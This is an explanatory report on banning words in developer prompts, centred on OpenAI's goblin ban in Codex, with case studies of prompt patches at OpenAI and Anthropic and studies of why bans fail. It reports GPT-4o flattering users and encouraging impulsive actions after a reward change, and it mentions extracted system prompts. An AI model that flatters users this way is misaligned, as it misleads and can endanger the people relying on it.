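# Banning a topic in the developer prompt to stop an unwanted model habit

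## Developer prompts, topic bans and model habits

In April 2026, OpenAI's instructions for GPT-5.5 in Codex, its programming assistant, included the line "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures", with an exception for creatures that are beyond doubt relevant to the user's request (Willison, 2026). OpenAI added the line to curb the model's habit of putting such creatures into its metaphors (OpenAI, *Where the goblins came from*, 2026).

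GPT-5.5 is a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The user's question is only part of that text. The model's maker, or a company that builds a product on the model, puts its own instructions before the question, and users usually do not see them. These instructions are called the developer prompt, or often the "system prompt". A topic ban is a line in the developer prompt that forbids the model to mention a word or subject, with or without exceptions.

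### How a request reaches the model

Bolin, who works on Codex at OpenAI, wrote *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) three months before the goblin line became public. It describes how Codex sends a user's request to OpenAI's servers. When the user types a request, the Codex program on their computer builds a package with three main parts and sends it.

One part holds general instructions. If the user's settings specify a file, Codex takes the instructions from there. Otherwise, it uses the "base instructions" that OpenAI bundles with each model. The goblin line was in the base instructions. Another part lists and describes the tools that the model may ask Codex to run: a shell for executing commands, a planning tool, a web search, and anything else the user has connected. The last part is a list of messages. Codex starts it with a developer message about which folders the model may write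 to and when it must ask permission. It then adds any developer instructions from the user's settings, instructions from several other places (including files kept with the project), and a note on the current folder. The user's request comes last.

When a programmer types a short request about a failing test, Codex sends it to the model with much longer instructions. The base instructions for GPT-5.5 alone ran to over 3,500 words and stated the goblin ban twice, according to the Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'*. Codex sends all of this text again after each tool use, with the new results added at the end, so the ban is present at every step of a long task.

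Each item in the package has a role, and the roles have an order of priority: system, developer, user, assistant. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, gives developer messages authority over user messages when the two conflict. OpenAI has since revised the document, most recently in August 2026 according to its *Model Release Notes*. OpenAI trains its models to follow the order of priority, but the 2025 Spec acknowledges that OpenAI's production models do not yet fully match it. The priority of a developer's ban therefore depends on how well the model has learned the order, because the software does not enforce it.

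That is easier to see in the text the model receives. OpenAI publishes the format for its gpt-oss models, whose parameters anyone can download, and the format imitates the interface that Codex uses. One worked example starts with a system message giving the date and the level of reasoning effort. Next comes a developer message that asks for a friendly tone and describes some weather functions, followed by the user's question about the weather in San Francisco. The model receives all three messages as one continuous string, with special markers showing where each message begins and ends and whose it is.

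Software then cuts the string into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, each with a number in the model's vocabulary. From the sequence so far, the model computes a score *z* for every token in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence, and the calculation starts again for the next.

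A topic ban adds a few tokens near the beginning of the input to this calculation. They may greatly lower the score for "goblin" at the point where the model would otherwise have written it. But the word stays in the vocabulary, and because the exponential of any finite score is greater than zero, the model always gives it some probability. (In practice, the software often ignores the least likely tokens when it picks, so a word with a low enough probability may have no chance of being picked.) To rule a word out altogether, a developer needs a decoding-time ban, in which software blocks specified tokens before each pick, regardless of their scores.

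In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) measured how likely one small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was to use a word with and without an order not to use it. The test used 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer, such as the capital of France. Rana calls the word's probability without the order "semantic pressure". Where this was 0.8 or higher, the same order lowered the probability by an average of 0.90 in prompts where the ban worked and 0.19 in those where it failed.

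### What counts as a verbal tic

A model can use a word often without it being a bad habit. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review with a cutoff of 1 October 2026, defines a verbal tic as a "recurrent expression or discourse pattern only weakly tied to local communicative need". To identify a tic, an observer needs to see the expression recur, either across comparable contexts or within one long conversation, and needs some reason to think that the contexts did not call for it.

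Raw frequency is not enough to identify an unwanted habit, as Wu and colleagues point out, because technical writing has to repeat its terms. A model's responses should be compared with text that serves a similar purpose for similar readers. The review proposes two separate counts: the share of responses in which a pattern occurs, and the share in which a reader judges at least one occurrence unnecessary or inappropriate.

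Suppose 12 of 1,000 answers from a coding assistant contain "goblin", or 1.2 per cent. If 10 of the 12 are for people building a fantasy game with a goblin in it, the word is out of place in only 0.2 per cent of answers, and there is not much of a tic to fix. If all 12 are about database errors, the word is out of place in the full 1.2 per cent. A word search can't distinguish these cases, so somebody has to read the answers. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's training data for other odd creatures, it classed raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tic words but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

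The review also sorts tics by form. Some are single favourite words, such as "delve", while others are stock openings and closings, formulaic contrasts, routine praise or canned sympathy. A list of forbidden words suits the first kind well but the rest badly, because a formulaic contrast can use any words. The goblins belong partly to both kinds, because the words were conspicuous but were also part of a habit of making whimsical comparisons.

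Wu and colleagues drew their proposed framework from other people's research and did not collect new model responses to test it. It is still a more useful definition than a word count, because readers can tell from it what they would have to check.

### Style habits, safety limits and secrets

Developers write "never mention X" for different reasons. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, give as typical examples instructions not to mention violence, to avoid political persuasion and not to reveal confidential information. These have much the same grammar as the goblin line, but the consequences of a failure are different.

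A safety or legal limit exists because a single bad answer may hurt someone or break the law, so a line in a prompt would be a weak defence on its own. The OpenAI Model Spec puts the most serious of these limits at the "root" level, where no developer or user can override them, and OpenAI backs the document with usage policies, testing and monitoring.

Commercial secrets are a different case because a single leak defeats the purpose of the ban. For example, a shop may not want its support assistant to discuss a product before launch. The ban also adds a risk, because it has to name the product. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* warns developers that a model's unedited reasoning can reveal rules from its instructions, and gives this as one reason not to show that reasoning to users.

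The stakes are lower with a style habit. OpenAI describes one "little goblin" in an answer as harmless and perhaps charming; the problem was the repetition. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reproduces the goblin line alongside rules about how much context to give and matching the answer's tone to the model's personality, which also suggests that the stakes were low. OpenAI even published a command that starts Codex without the goblin lines, for users who like the creatures, which would be strange if the lines were a safety rule.

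From here on, this report discusses style bans. Because an occasional failure does little harm, a developer can judge such a ban by how often it works rather than expecting it to work every time. For the same reason, the ban's side effects matter more, since a rule that spares readers a few silly metaphors isn't worth having if it also makes the assistant worse at its work.

### Where habits come from

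A model's habits come from training, which sets its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions. After the model first learns from general text, developers shape its conduct with further methods, two of which contributed to the goblin habit.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, a scoring procedure rates each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model trains on its own outputs, which developers call rollouts, so nobody has to write out correct answers.

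The score in this process, called the reward signal, may come from a test that code passes or fails, from human preferences, or from another model that grades answers. Training strengthens whatever tends to go with a high score, including things that nobody meant to reward. OpenAI wanted a playful style for "Nerdy", one of the personalities that ChatGPT users could select. The reward designed for it tended to be higher for answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than for answers to the same task without those words. OpenAI applied this reward only under the Nerdy personality, but the words also became more common when that personality was not in use.

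Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers by raising the probability of the tokens in them. People write some of the examples, and models write others. If a model with a verbal tic wrote the examples, the new model is trained to imitate the tic too. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5.

Unlike both of these methods, a developer prompt does not alter the model's parameters, so a ban works only while it is in the prompt. A ban can suppress a habit for months, but if the developer deletes it, the model will have the same inclinations as before on the next request.

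### Three possible results of a ban

A ban can lead to suppression, displacement or over-application, and one ban may well produce all of them at once.

Suppression means that the banned words appear less often than they do with the same prompts without the ban. This comparison is needed because the rate can also fall for other reasons. For example, mentions of goblins and gremlins dropped in GPT-5.4 Thinking after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. A developer who had added a ban that same week could easily have credited the ban for the drop. A ban can also make the forbidden word more likely by putting it into the text that the model continues from, an effect called priming.

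Displacement means that the habit continues in other words or another form after the banned words become rarer. Ramnauth and Scassellati give the example of a model told to describe a kitchen without mentioning knives, which may never use the word but still fill the description with chopping and cutting boards. In their experiments on small open models, the forbidden concept still measurably influenced texts that avoided the word. Similarly, Codex might stop calling a stubborn bug a goblin and call it a saboteur or a curse instead. Wu and colleagues make the related point that a list of banned words can change the surface of an answer without changing its judgments. In each of these cases, the ban would look completely successful if it were measured only by counting the banned words.

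Over-application means that the model avoids the banned word where the task needs it, or extends the ban to things its author never had in mind. This can easily happen with a coding assistant, since programmers write games with trolls in them and use software with animal names, such as pandas, a standard tool for data analysis. To find over-application, a tester needs prompts whose correct answer includes the banned word, and ordinary usage may contain few of them. The goblin line has an exception for relevant creatures that should protect such cases, but the exception is narrow and the model has to decide when it applies. The line also covers more than the words that OpenAI had classed as tics. Its phrase "other animals or creatures" includes frogs, even though the model's mentions of frogs were mostly legitimate.

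## Why OpenAI banned goblins and when labs patch habits by prompt

OpenAI had known about the goblins for months before it banned them in Codex. After it launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company looked into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to check those words too. According to its report of 29 April 2026, OpenAI found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent.

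Without the researcher's request, OpenAI might have taken longer to notice the habit, because no test score had fallen and no training measurement had jumped. A rise of 175 per cent means 2.75 times as many mentions, but they may still have been rare. If one answer in 10,000 had contained a goblin before, fewer than three in 10,000 would contain one afterwards, and most users would never see any. OpenAI did not find the level especially alarming at the time.

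### How the Nerdy personality spread the habit

With GPT-5.4, a few months later, OpenAI and its users noticed a bigger rise. This time the company checked where in ChatGPT the goblins were, and found them clustered among users who had selected the Nerdy personality. Nerdy produced only 2.5 per cent of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of "goblin". It follows that an average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many goblins as an average response from the rest of ChatGPT:

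(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

OpenAI reasoned that a trend picked up from the internet would have spread more evenly. The remaining third of the mentions came from outside Nerdy. Some of those were surely in answers about fantasy games and folklore, which these figures don't count separately.

Part of the explanation was the personality's system prompt, which included the line "You must undercut pretension through playful use of language". But goblins seemed to become more common with each new model, so OpenAI suspected that something in training was amplifying them.

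To find out, OpenAI used Codex to examine answers its models had produced during reinforcement learning. For each task, it compared how the reward signals had scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" and answers containing neither. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score answers containing either word higher in 76.2 per cent of the audited datasets.

Comparing answers to the same task was a good idea, because goblins might otherwise just have been common in the kinds of task that earn high scores. The comparison still can't separate the effect of the word from the effect of the surrounding style, because an answer that mentions a gremlin is probably more playful throughout, and OpenAI had designed the reward to favour playfulness. The 76.2 per cent is also the share of datasets that showed the advantage, not the size of the advantage.

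The reward alone did not explain the goblins outside Nerdy, so the company tracked mentions during training, both with and without the Nerdy prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, so goblins could be spreading outside Nerdy while remaining rare there. For example, if the rate with the prompt had tripled from 1 in 100 answers to 3 in 100, the rate without it might have risen from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000.

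OpenAI concluded that the habit probably transferred from the Nerdy training to other answers. The evidence fits this conclusion, but the report does not include the most direct test, which would be to retrain the same model without the Nerdy reward and see whether its mentions of goblins still increased.

### The feedback loop

OpenAI describes how a habit like this can feed on itself in five steps:

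1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word, such as "goblin".
3. The word becomes more common in the answers that the model produces during training.
4. Developers reuse some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model becomes even more likely to produce the word.

Up to the third step, removing the reward would stop training from pushing the model towards goblins. From the fourth step on, a later model can also learn the habit from the example answers, even if nobody rewards it and the Nerdy personality no longer exists.

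GPT-5.5 fits this account. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it used "goblin" and "gremlin" more than GPT-5.4 did. The report does not separate the effect of the reward on this habit from that of the creature words in the model's fine-tuning data.

### Why GPT-5.5 got a ban

OpenAI had already started training GPT-5.5 when it found the cause of the goblin habit, so the discovery came too late to fix that model's training. It corrected the reward and the data for future training. Employees noticed the goblins immediately when they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, and OpenAI added the ban to the developer prompt.

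OpenAI does not discuss what else it could have done at that point, but the alternatives look poor. It could have delayed the release to train the model further. It could have kept GPT-5.4 in Codex, but that would have held back a newer model because of its metaphors, and GPT-5.4 had the same habit. Adding a line to the prompt took little work by comparison and could ship with the product.

Meanwhile, users were posting their own examples, some of which appear in Techflie's *OpenAI really really really wants GPT 5.5 to stop randomly talking about* (2026). GPT-5.5 recommended a type of camera equipment to one user in case they wanted "filthy neon sparkle goblin mode". It told the founder of a programming tool that it would not leave a "little perf gremlin" running unattended ("perf" means performance). An OpenAI engineer replied, "I thought we fixed this sorry." Screenshots like these can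 reveal that a habit exists, but they can't show how often it occurs or whether the ban was in the prompt at the time.

The evaluation site Arena.ai also found an increase with GPT-5.5, according to Techflie. Visitors compare answers from different models on Arena's own site, where GPT-5.5 would normally run without the Codex instructions. The increase therefore suggests how the model behaves when nobody has told it to avoid creatures, but it can't show how much difference the ban makes in Codex.

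OpenAI did not publish how often Codex mentioned goblins with and without the ban, so its report does not show how much the ban reduced the habit. The report's figures cover how the habit grew and where it came from, and OpenAI describes the ban only as a measure "to mitigate" the problem.

### The GPT-4o patch of April 2025

A year earlier, OpenAI had changed a prompt to deal with a more serious habit, sycophancy. An update had made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, flatter users, agree with them too readily, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions.

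According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It watched early use and user feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt "to mitigate much of the negative impact quickly". The new prompt was its only remedy until Monday, when it began to return ChatGPT to the previous version of GPT-4o. That took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

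OpenAI did not publish the two prompts, but someone extracted them from ChatGPT, and the programmer Simon Willison compared them in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (2025). The old prompt included an instruction to "try to match the user's vibe". The new one banned a manner of answering rather than a list of words, with instructions to be warm but honest and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

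According to Willison, OpenAI confirmed that the old prompt's line about the user's vibe was not the cause and that the new prompt was a temporary workaround during the rollback. The old prompt had at first seemed to be the cause. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, had written that the company launched with a system message that had unintended effects and then found an "antidote".

The sycophancy came from training. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made the model more sycophantic.

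OpenAI's tests before the launch had mostly looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a launch measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. As with the goblins, people noticed the habit before any test detected it. This is one reason developers so often end up patching a model after they have finished training it.

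OpenAI had good reason to treat the two habits differently. It could undo the whole update that made GPT-4o sycophantic because the previous version was usable. Sycophancy could also harm people, for example by encouraging someone in a crisis, so a partial remedy was acceptable only for a short time.

However, the GPT-4o case offers little evidence of how well prompt patches work, because the rollback began within hours of the new prompt and OpenAI did not report a separate effect for either. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it still planned to refine its system prompts, along with its training techniques, to steer the model away from flattery.

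### Word bans in Claude's prompts

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes the core prompts for its chat apps and keeps the old versions online, so outsiders can see when it adds or removes a style ban. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, Willison (2025) compares such prompts to warning signs, which often hint that somebody once did something very stupid, and suggests reading them as a list of what the model used to do.

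*Comparing System Prompts Across Claude Versions* (2025) reports that Anthropic removed several such lines from the system prompt when it moved from Claude 3.7 to Claude 4. They were short instructions for known weaknesses, such as counting the letters in a word or using hackneyed images in poems. When the article's author asked Claude how many R's there are in "strawberry", it answered correctly, which suggested that Anthropic had dealt with the counting weakness in training.

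The Claude 4 prompt also contained a new ban on starting a response by calling a question or idea "good, great, fascinating, profound, excellent, or any other positive adjective". The article suggests that Anthropic added this line in response to the GPT-4o episode a month before, when it was too late to train the new model differently. This is the author's inference, and the article includes no confirmation from Anthropic. The prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 of April 2026 no longer contained the ban.

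Anthropic dropped a ban on three words and later restored it. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (2026), Willison found that Anthropic had told Claude to avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward" in the prompt for Opus 4.6, but removed the instruction for Opus 4.7. The ban returned in the first prompt for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic published in July 2026 and which appears in English on its Indonesian page *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026). Anthropic now also gave a reason, saying that Claude is honest by default and that such words "come off as disingenuous". In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) found the same passage in the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 and described it as a response to a common complaint. The Opus 4.7 prompts collected in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026)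 still did not include it.

| Model | Prompt of | Ban on the three words |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Present |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | Absent |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | Present, with a reason |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | Present, with a reason |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9 November 2026 | Present, with a reason |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 November 2026 | Absent |

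According to Willison, Anthropic removed the ban "presumably" because Opus 4.7 no longer had the habit. If he was right, the habit returned with Opus 5, and a fix in one model's training did not carry over to the next. But Anthropic may have removed the line for some other reason and restored it when users kept complaining. The prompts alone don't show which explanation is correct, but they do suggest that Anthropic decides on the ban separately for each model, because it revised the Opus 4.7 prompt on 9 November, the same day as the Opus 5 prompt, and again left the three words out.

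A missing line is also hard to interpret because a ban could be in an unpublished part of the prompt. Willison asked Fable 5.1 about a conversation-ending tool that its published prompt doesn't mention. The model's reply gave detailed rules and attributed them to extra blocks of instructions that Anthropic adds for particular features. Models' descriptions of their own instructions can be wrong, but Willison concluded that crucial parts of the prompt remain unpublished.

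By 30 October, three months after releasing Opus 5, Anthropic had extended its list of things for that model to avoid. The list now included "not X, but Y" framing, asides between dashes, sentences that build to a reveal after a colon, and stock phrases such as "worth noting". Most of these are patterns rather than particular words. In the same passage, Anthropic asks for short, direct sentences and the plain manner of a knowledgeable person talking.

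### Grounds for and against a prompt patch

The main argument for a prompt patch is speed. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions the night it recognised the problem, whereas restoring the old model took another day or so and improving the training took longer still. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI, so even one day mattered. A prompt patch is fast partly because a lab can write one before anyone understands the cause. The GPT-4o patch may have helped even though, when it went out, an OpenAI employee was still giving an explanation that turned out to be wrong.

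A developer can also easily undo a prompt patch. If a ban on creatures causes trouble for people who write games, the developer can delete the line, and the change applies from the next request. A correction made in training is much harder to reverse, because it changes parameters that the model also uses for other things.

The third advantage is that a patch can apply to only one product. A metaphor that irritates a programmer may please someone using the same model to write a children's story. OpenAI could ban mentions of creatures in Codex and allow them elsewhere. To do the same through training, it would have to teach the model to behave differently in different settings, and training can fail to confine a habit to one setting, as had just happened with the Nerdy reward.

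The drawback of this last advantage is that every other product remains unprotected. Anthropic's *System prompts* says that the published prompts cover the Claude website and mobile apps, and that updates to them do not apply to the API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own software. Those companies get the same model and, if the model has the same habit, must write their own bans. They may not know they need one until their customers complain.

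The larger objection is that a ban leaves the cause in place. If a reward still favours goblins, or example answers still contain them, the next model may well have the habit too. A ban that works could even make this more likely by hiding the problem. OpenAI started its investigations because users and employees kept running into goblins, and fewer people would have reported them if a prompt line had hidden most of them in November. Developers therefore have reason to record the habit properly before patching it, and to keep measuring the model without the patch.

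Patches also accumulate. Each adds only a few dozen tokens, but the model has to process all of them with every request. According to *Comparing System Prompts Across Claude Versions*, the Claude 4 prompt was about 23,000 tokens long, or over 11 per cent of the text the model could take in at once. Style bans made up very little of that, and most of it had nothing to do with habits. Still, a developer who adds lines and never removes any will eventually have a prompt that nobody fully understands.

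Finally, a ban can draw attention to the habit it was meant to hide. OpenAI publishes the Codex program on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and Gizmodo found the line banning goblins there. Many people who had never seen Codex mention a goblin read about the ban in the news. The coverage was mostly funny for OpenAI, but similar coverage might be less welcome at a bank.

### Questions for a team to answer

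Suppose a small company sells a coding assistant built on another company's model. The assistant keeps calling bugs "gremlins", and a few customers have complained. Before the team adds a ban, it should be able to answer the following questions.

1. How often is the word out of place? The team searches 2,000 recent answers and finds "gremlin" in 40. When people read these, 6 turn out to be about Gremlin, a language for querying databases, so the word is out of place in 34 answers, or 1.7 per cent. If it had been 1 answer in 2,000, the team could reasonably have left it alone.

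2. What happens if the ban fails now and then? Here, a customer reads one more silly metaphor. If the assistant were encouraging customers to delete their backups, a line in the prompt would be at most a stopgap while the team withdrew the model or added a stronger safeguard.

3. Is there an earlier version without the habit? If the previous model was nearly as good and had no gremlins, going back to it may be simpler than a ban. OpenAI had this option with GPT-4o. The team should check that the old version is really free of the habit, because GPT-5.4 would have been a poor refuge from goblins.

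4. Can the team change the training, and when would customers notice? A company that uses someone else's model usually can't. It can report the habit to the maker and wait, but its customers would see the gremlins in the meantime. A developer that trains its own models should ask whether the next one will arrive in weeks or in a year, since the ban has to cover that gap.

5. Can someone describe the habit in a line or two? "Gremlin" is easy to name. If the complaint is that the assistant sounds smug, the team has no word to ban, and it would probably do better to describe the tone it wants.

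6. Do customers ever need the word? Some of them do, as the 6 answers about the database language show. The team can still go ahead, but the ban needs an exception, and those 6 requests should go into the test.

7. Where else do people use the model? Perhaps the company also runs a support chat on it, with a separate prompt. The team should look for gremlins there too before it decides whether both products need the line.

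8. Who will remove the ban, and what would persuade them to? Anthropic's changes suggest that a new model is a natural time to look again. Someone on the team should have the job of running the same requests through the new model without the ban, and should keep the original 2,000 answers for comparison.

In this example, the answers favour a ban because the habit is common enough to annoy people, a failure does little harm, the team can't retrain the model, and the word is easy to name. If an earlier version without gremlins were available at the same price and quality, the team would have a good reason to use that instead.

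## Whether a ban stops the model from using the word

OpenAI has not published how often Codex mentions goblins with and without the ban. Researchers have made this comparison for other models and other banned expressions, and their results differ widely. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) told models not to use em dashes. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote none, while GPT-4.1 still wrote about four in every 1,000 words.

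These differences arise partly because some expressions are much more likely than others before any ban. Rana's test forbidding Qwen to give the obvious one-word answer shows how much this matters.

### One-word answers and baseline probability

Some of the 2,500 prompts are idioms with the last word missing ("Spill the ___"), some ask for facts or everyday knowledge, and some are deliberately surreal. To check that the expected answers were natural, Rana had another language model answer each prompt without seeing the expected word, and kept only the prompts where its answer matched that word.

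Qwen then received each prompt in two versions. One asked for exactly one English word, and the other also named the expected word and told the model not to use it. The model answered the second version of each prompt 16 times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and Rana counted how many of the 40,000 answers contained the forbidden word.

The baseline probability is the probability, without the order, that the answer begins with the expected word. It includes every capitalisation of the word but not longer words, so "PARIS" counts and "Parisian" does not. Rana fitted this formula to the results:

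p(violation) = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 × P₀)

P₀ is the baseline probability, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the baseline probability is 0.1, the sum in brackets is −2.67 and the formula predicts that the model will break the ban in about 6 per cent of answers. If it is 0.9, the sum is −0.47 and the prediction rises to about 39 per cent.

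The observed rates follow the same trend, though not exactly:

| Baseline probability | Prompts | Answers that broke the ban | Formula at the middle of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5% | 6% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14% | 11% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21% | 17% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 22% | 27% |
| 0.8 and above | 903 | 44% | 39% |

These are averages over many prompts. Prompts with the same baseline probability often had very different violation rates, so the formula poorly predicts the rate for any single prompt.

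The ban prevented roughly half of the mentions or more. The model still gave the word 44 per cent of the time, but it would have done so at least 80 per cent of the time without the ban.

The results for unlikely words are less encouraging. In 942 of the 1,004 prompts below 0.2, the model's most likely answer avoided the forbidden word, and the order lowered the word's probability by only 0.02 on average, because there was little to lower. In the other 62, the order raised the probability by an average of 0.41. The average fall over the whole group is therefore

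(942 × 0.02 − 62 × 0.41) / 1,004 ≈ −0.007

which is no fall at all. In this test, a ban on a word that the model was unlikely to use did nothing on average, and in a few cases it did harm.

### How the order fails

To study the failures, Rana had the software always pick the most likely token. The model then gave the forbidden word for 624 of the 2,500 prompts.

Most of these failures happened because the ban was too weak. In 40 per cent of them, it lowered the word's probability by more than 0.1, but not by enough to change the answer. In another third, it lowered the probability by 0.1 or less, or not at all. In the remaining 27 per cent, the ban raised the word's probability, which is called priming.

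The order also raised the word's probability in 13 per cent of the successes. Successes were three times as common as failures, so this was about 240 prompts, more than the 170 failures with priming. The model failed on about 41 per cent of the prompts where the order raised the probability, compared with 22 per cent of the rest. Priming is therefore a risk factor, but the model still avoided the word on most primed prompts. Some of the increases were probably noise, since running the same prompt in a different batch typically changed the probability by about 0.003.

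Rana also estimated which word Qwen would produce if it stopped after each of its 28 successive layers. In all the tests, the forbidden word had almost no probability through the first 22 layers and emerged in the last six. For prompts with a baseline probability of 0.8 or more, the order not to use the word lowered the final probability of its first token from 0.94 to 0.86 in the failures and from 0.93 to 0.22 in the successes. The probabilities without the order were too similar to distinguish the two groups.

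Each layer has two main parts. Attention brings in information from earlier in the text, and a feed-forward network then processes it at the current position. In the final layer, the feed-forward network raised the forbidden word's score by 12.4 points in the failures and 9.7 in the successes. Attention lowered the score by 0.8 points in the failures and 1.2 in the successes.

These differences might accompany the failures without causing them, so Rana used a test called activation patching. It copies the model's internal state at one layer from a run without the order into a run with the order. If the answer changes, that layer contributed to the order's effect. Rana did this for 250 prompts, one layer at a time, just before the model answered.

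Replacing the state in any of the first 18 layers changed the word's probability by less than 0.01. In the late layers, the replacement raised the probability by up to 0.38 in cases where the ban had worked, because it removed the suppression. Where the ban had failed, the replacement lowered the probability by up to 0.15, so the ban had made the word more likely in many of those cases. This result is partly due to Rana's sampling equally from all five ranges of baseline probability, which brought in many low-probability failures, where priming was common.

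The largest changes are less informative than they look, because replacing the state after the last layer replaces the whole prediction and so must restore the answer the model would have given without the instruction. The more useful finding is that the instruction affects the state behind the answer only late in the calculation. A developer who can edit only the prompt can't act on this directly.

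### The corrected version of the study

Rana has revised the study since it first appeared, and the figures above come from the revised version. The first version contained several errors:

- It counted overlapping spellings of a word more than once when it calculated the baseline probability, then capped the total at 1.
- It applied a normalisation step twice when estimating the last layer's answer.
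- The patching test reused stored results that earlier replacements had already altered.
- The prompts lacked the markers that the chat model expects, and the software padded batches of prompts on the wrong side.
- The margins of error treated the 16 answers to one prompt as if they were independent.
- It claimed to leave out prompts with a baseline probability below 0.2 but did not.

It also listed types of failure without checking how often the same signs appeared in successes. Such a check undermines one natural explanation of priming, that the model pays more attention to the forbidden word than to the words "Do not". Rana found this pattern in 90 per cent of failures but also in 93 per cent of successes, so it does not predict failure.

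Rana corrected the code and reran every experiment. Articles that quote the study may still use the old figures or the attention explanation, so it is worth checking which version they rely on.

### The white-bear analogy

People often explain failed bans by comparing them with human thought. In experiments published in 1987, the psychologist Daniel Wegner and three colleagues asked people to say their thoughts aloud while trying not to think of a white bear, and to ring a bell whenever it came to mind. People kept thinking of the bear. When later asked to think about it, they did so more often than people who had not first tried to suppress the thought. Psychologists call this ironic rebound. One explanation is that people have to keep a thought ready in order to check that they are avoiding it.

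Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, argue that language models behave similarly. They built ReboundBench, a set of 5,000 prompts, each with a topic and a forbidden word, followed by up to 1,024 tokens of distracting text. One prompt contains a request for a text about farm animals, a ban on the word "sheep", and then a sentence about cows and pigs. The researchers ran the prompts on nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, and measured how likely the forbidden word was to come next.

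In most of the models, the forbidden word was unusually likely just after the instruction, and the effect faded as the distracting text grew longer. Distracting text about the same topic produced the strongest effect.

"Unusually likely" here means more likely than after the longest distracting texts, where Mann and colleagues assume the instruction has worn off, not more likely than in a model that never received the instruction. Language models tend to repeat recent words, so a harmless sentence such as "I saw a sheep" could also make "sheep" more likely for a while. The comparison can't separate the effect of the ban from the effect of mentioning the word, so the result may not be ironic rebound, although it resembles it. The method also sets the average rebound after the longest texts to about zero, so it can't detect an effect that lasts that long.

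Mann and colleagues define another score that compares each prompt with a neutral one lacking the instruction. That score is closer to what a developer needs to know, but their detailed results for each model use the long-distance baseline. Even with the neutral comparison, the neutral prompt would have to include the word to show whether "do not" made a difference.

The results are in bits, and each bit doubles the probability. A rebound of 10 bits makes a word 1,024 times as likely, but a word that started at one in 100 million would still appear only about once in 100,000 times. Mann and colleagues measured probabilities without having the models write full answers, so the results do not measure how often a user would see the forbidden word.

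At least five of the nine models (GPT-2, GPT-NeoX, OPT, Bloom and Pythia) are older and were not trained to follow instructions, so there is little reason to expect them to obey a ban. GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI did train to follow instructions, showed little or no rebound. Its total rebound, summed over all distances, was at most 0.15 bits, compared with 0.21 to 4.35 bits for the other models. Mann and colleagues suggest that its fine-tuning may be the reason, but they did not test this.

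They also searched Llama 3 8B Instruct for the source of the effect by disabling one attention head at a time. Attention heads are the small units that make up the attention part of each layer. A few heads in the middle layers accounted for most of the effect. Rana's results point instead to the last layers, where replacing the output of attention alone had little effect. The two studies used different models and measures, so both may be right, but neither explanation is established for language models in general.

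Ramnauth and Scassellati found no consistent rebound inside the models they tested. A forbidden concept usually left weaker traces than one mentioned without a ban.

Another problem with the analogy is that the rebound in Wegner's experiment came after people had stopped suppressing the thought. The equivalent for Codex would be a surge in mentions of goblins after OpenAI deleted the ban, but a deleted ban leaves nothing in the model that could cause one. The risk with a topic ban is simpler. It puts the word in the prompt, and the model tends to repeat words it finds there.

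### Larger models and longer answers

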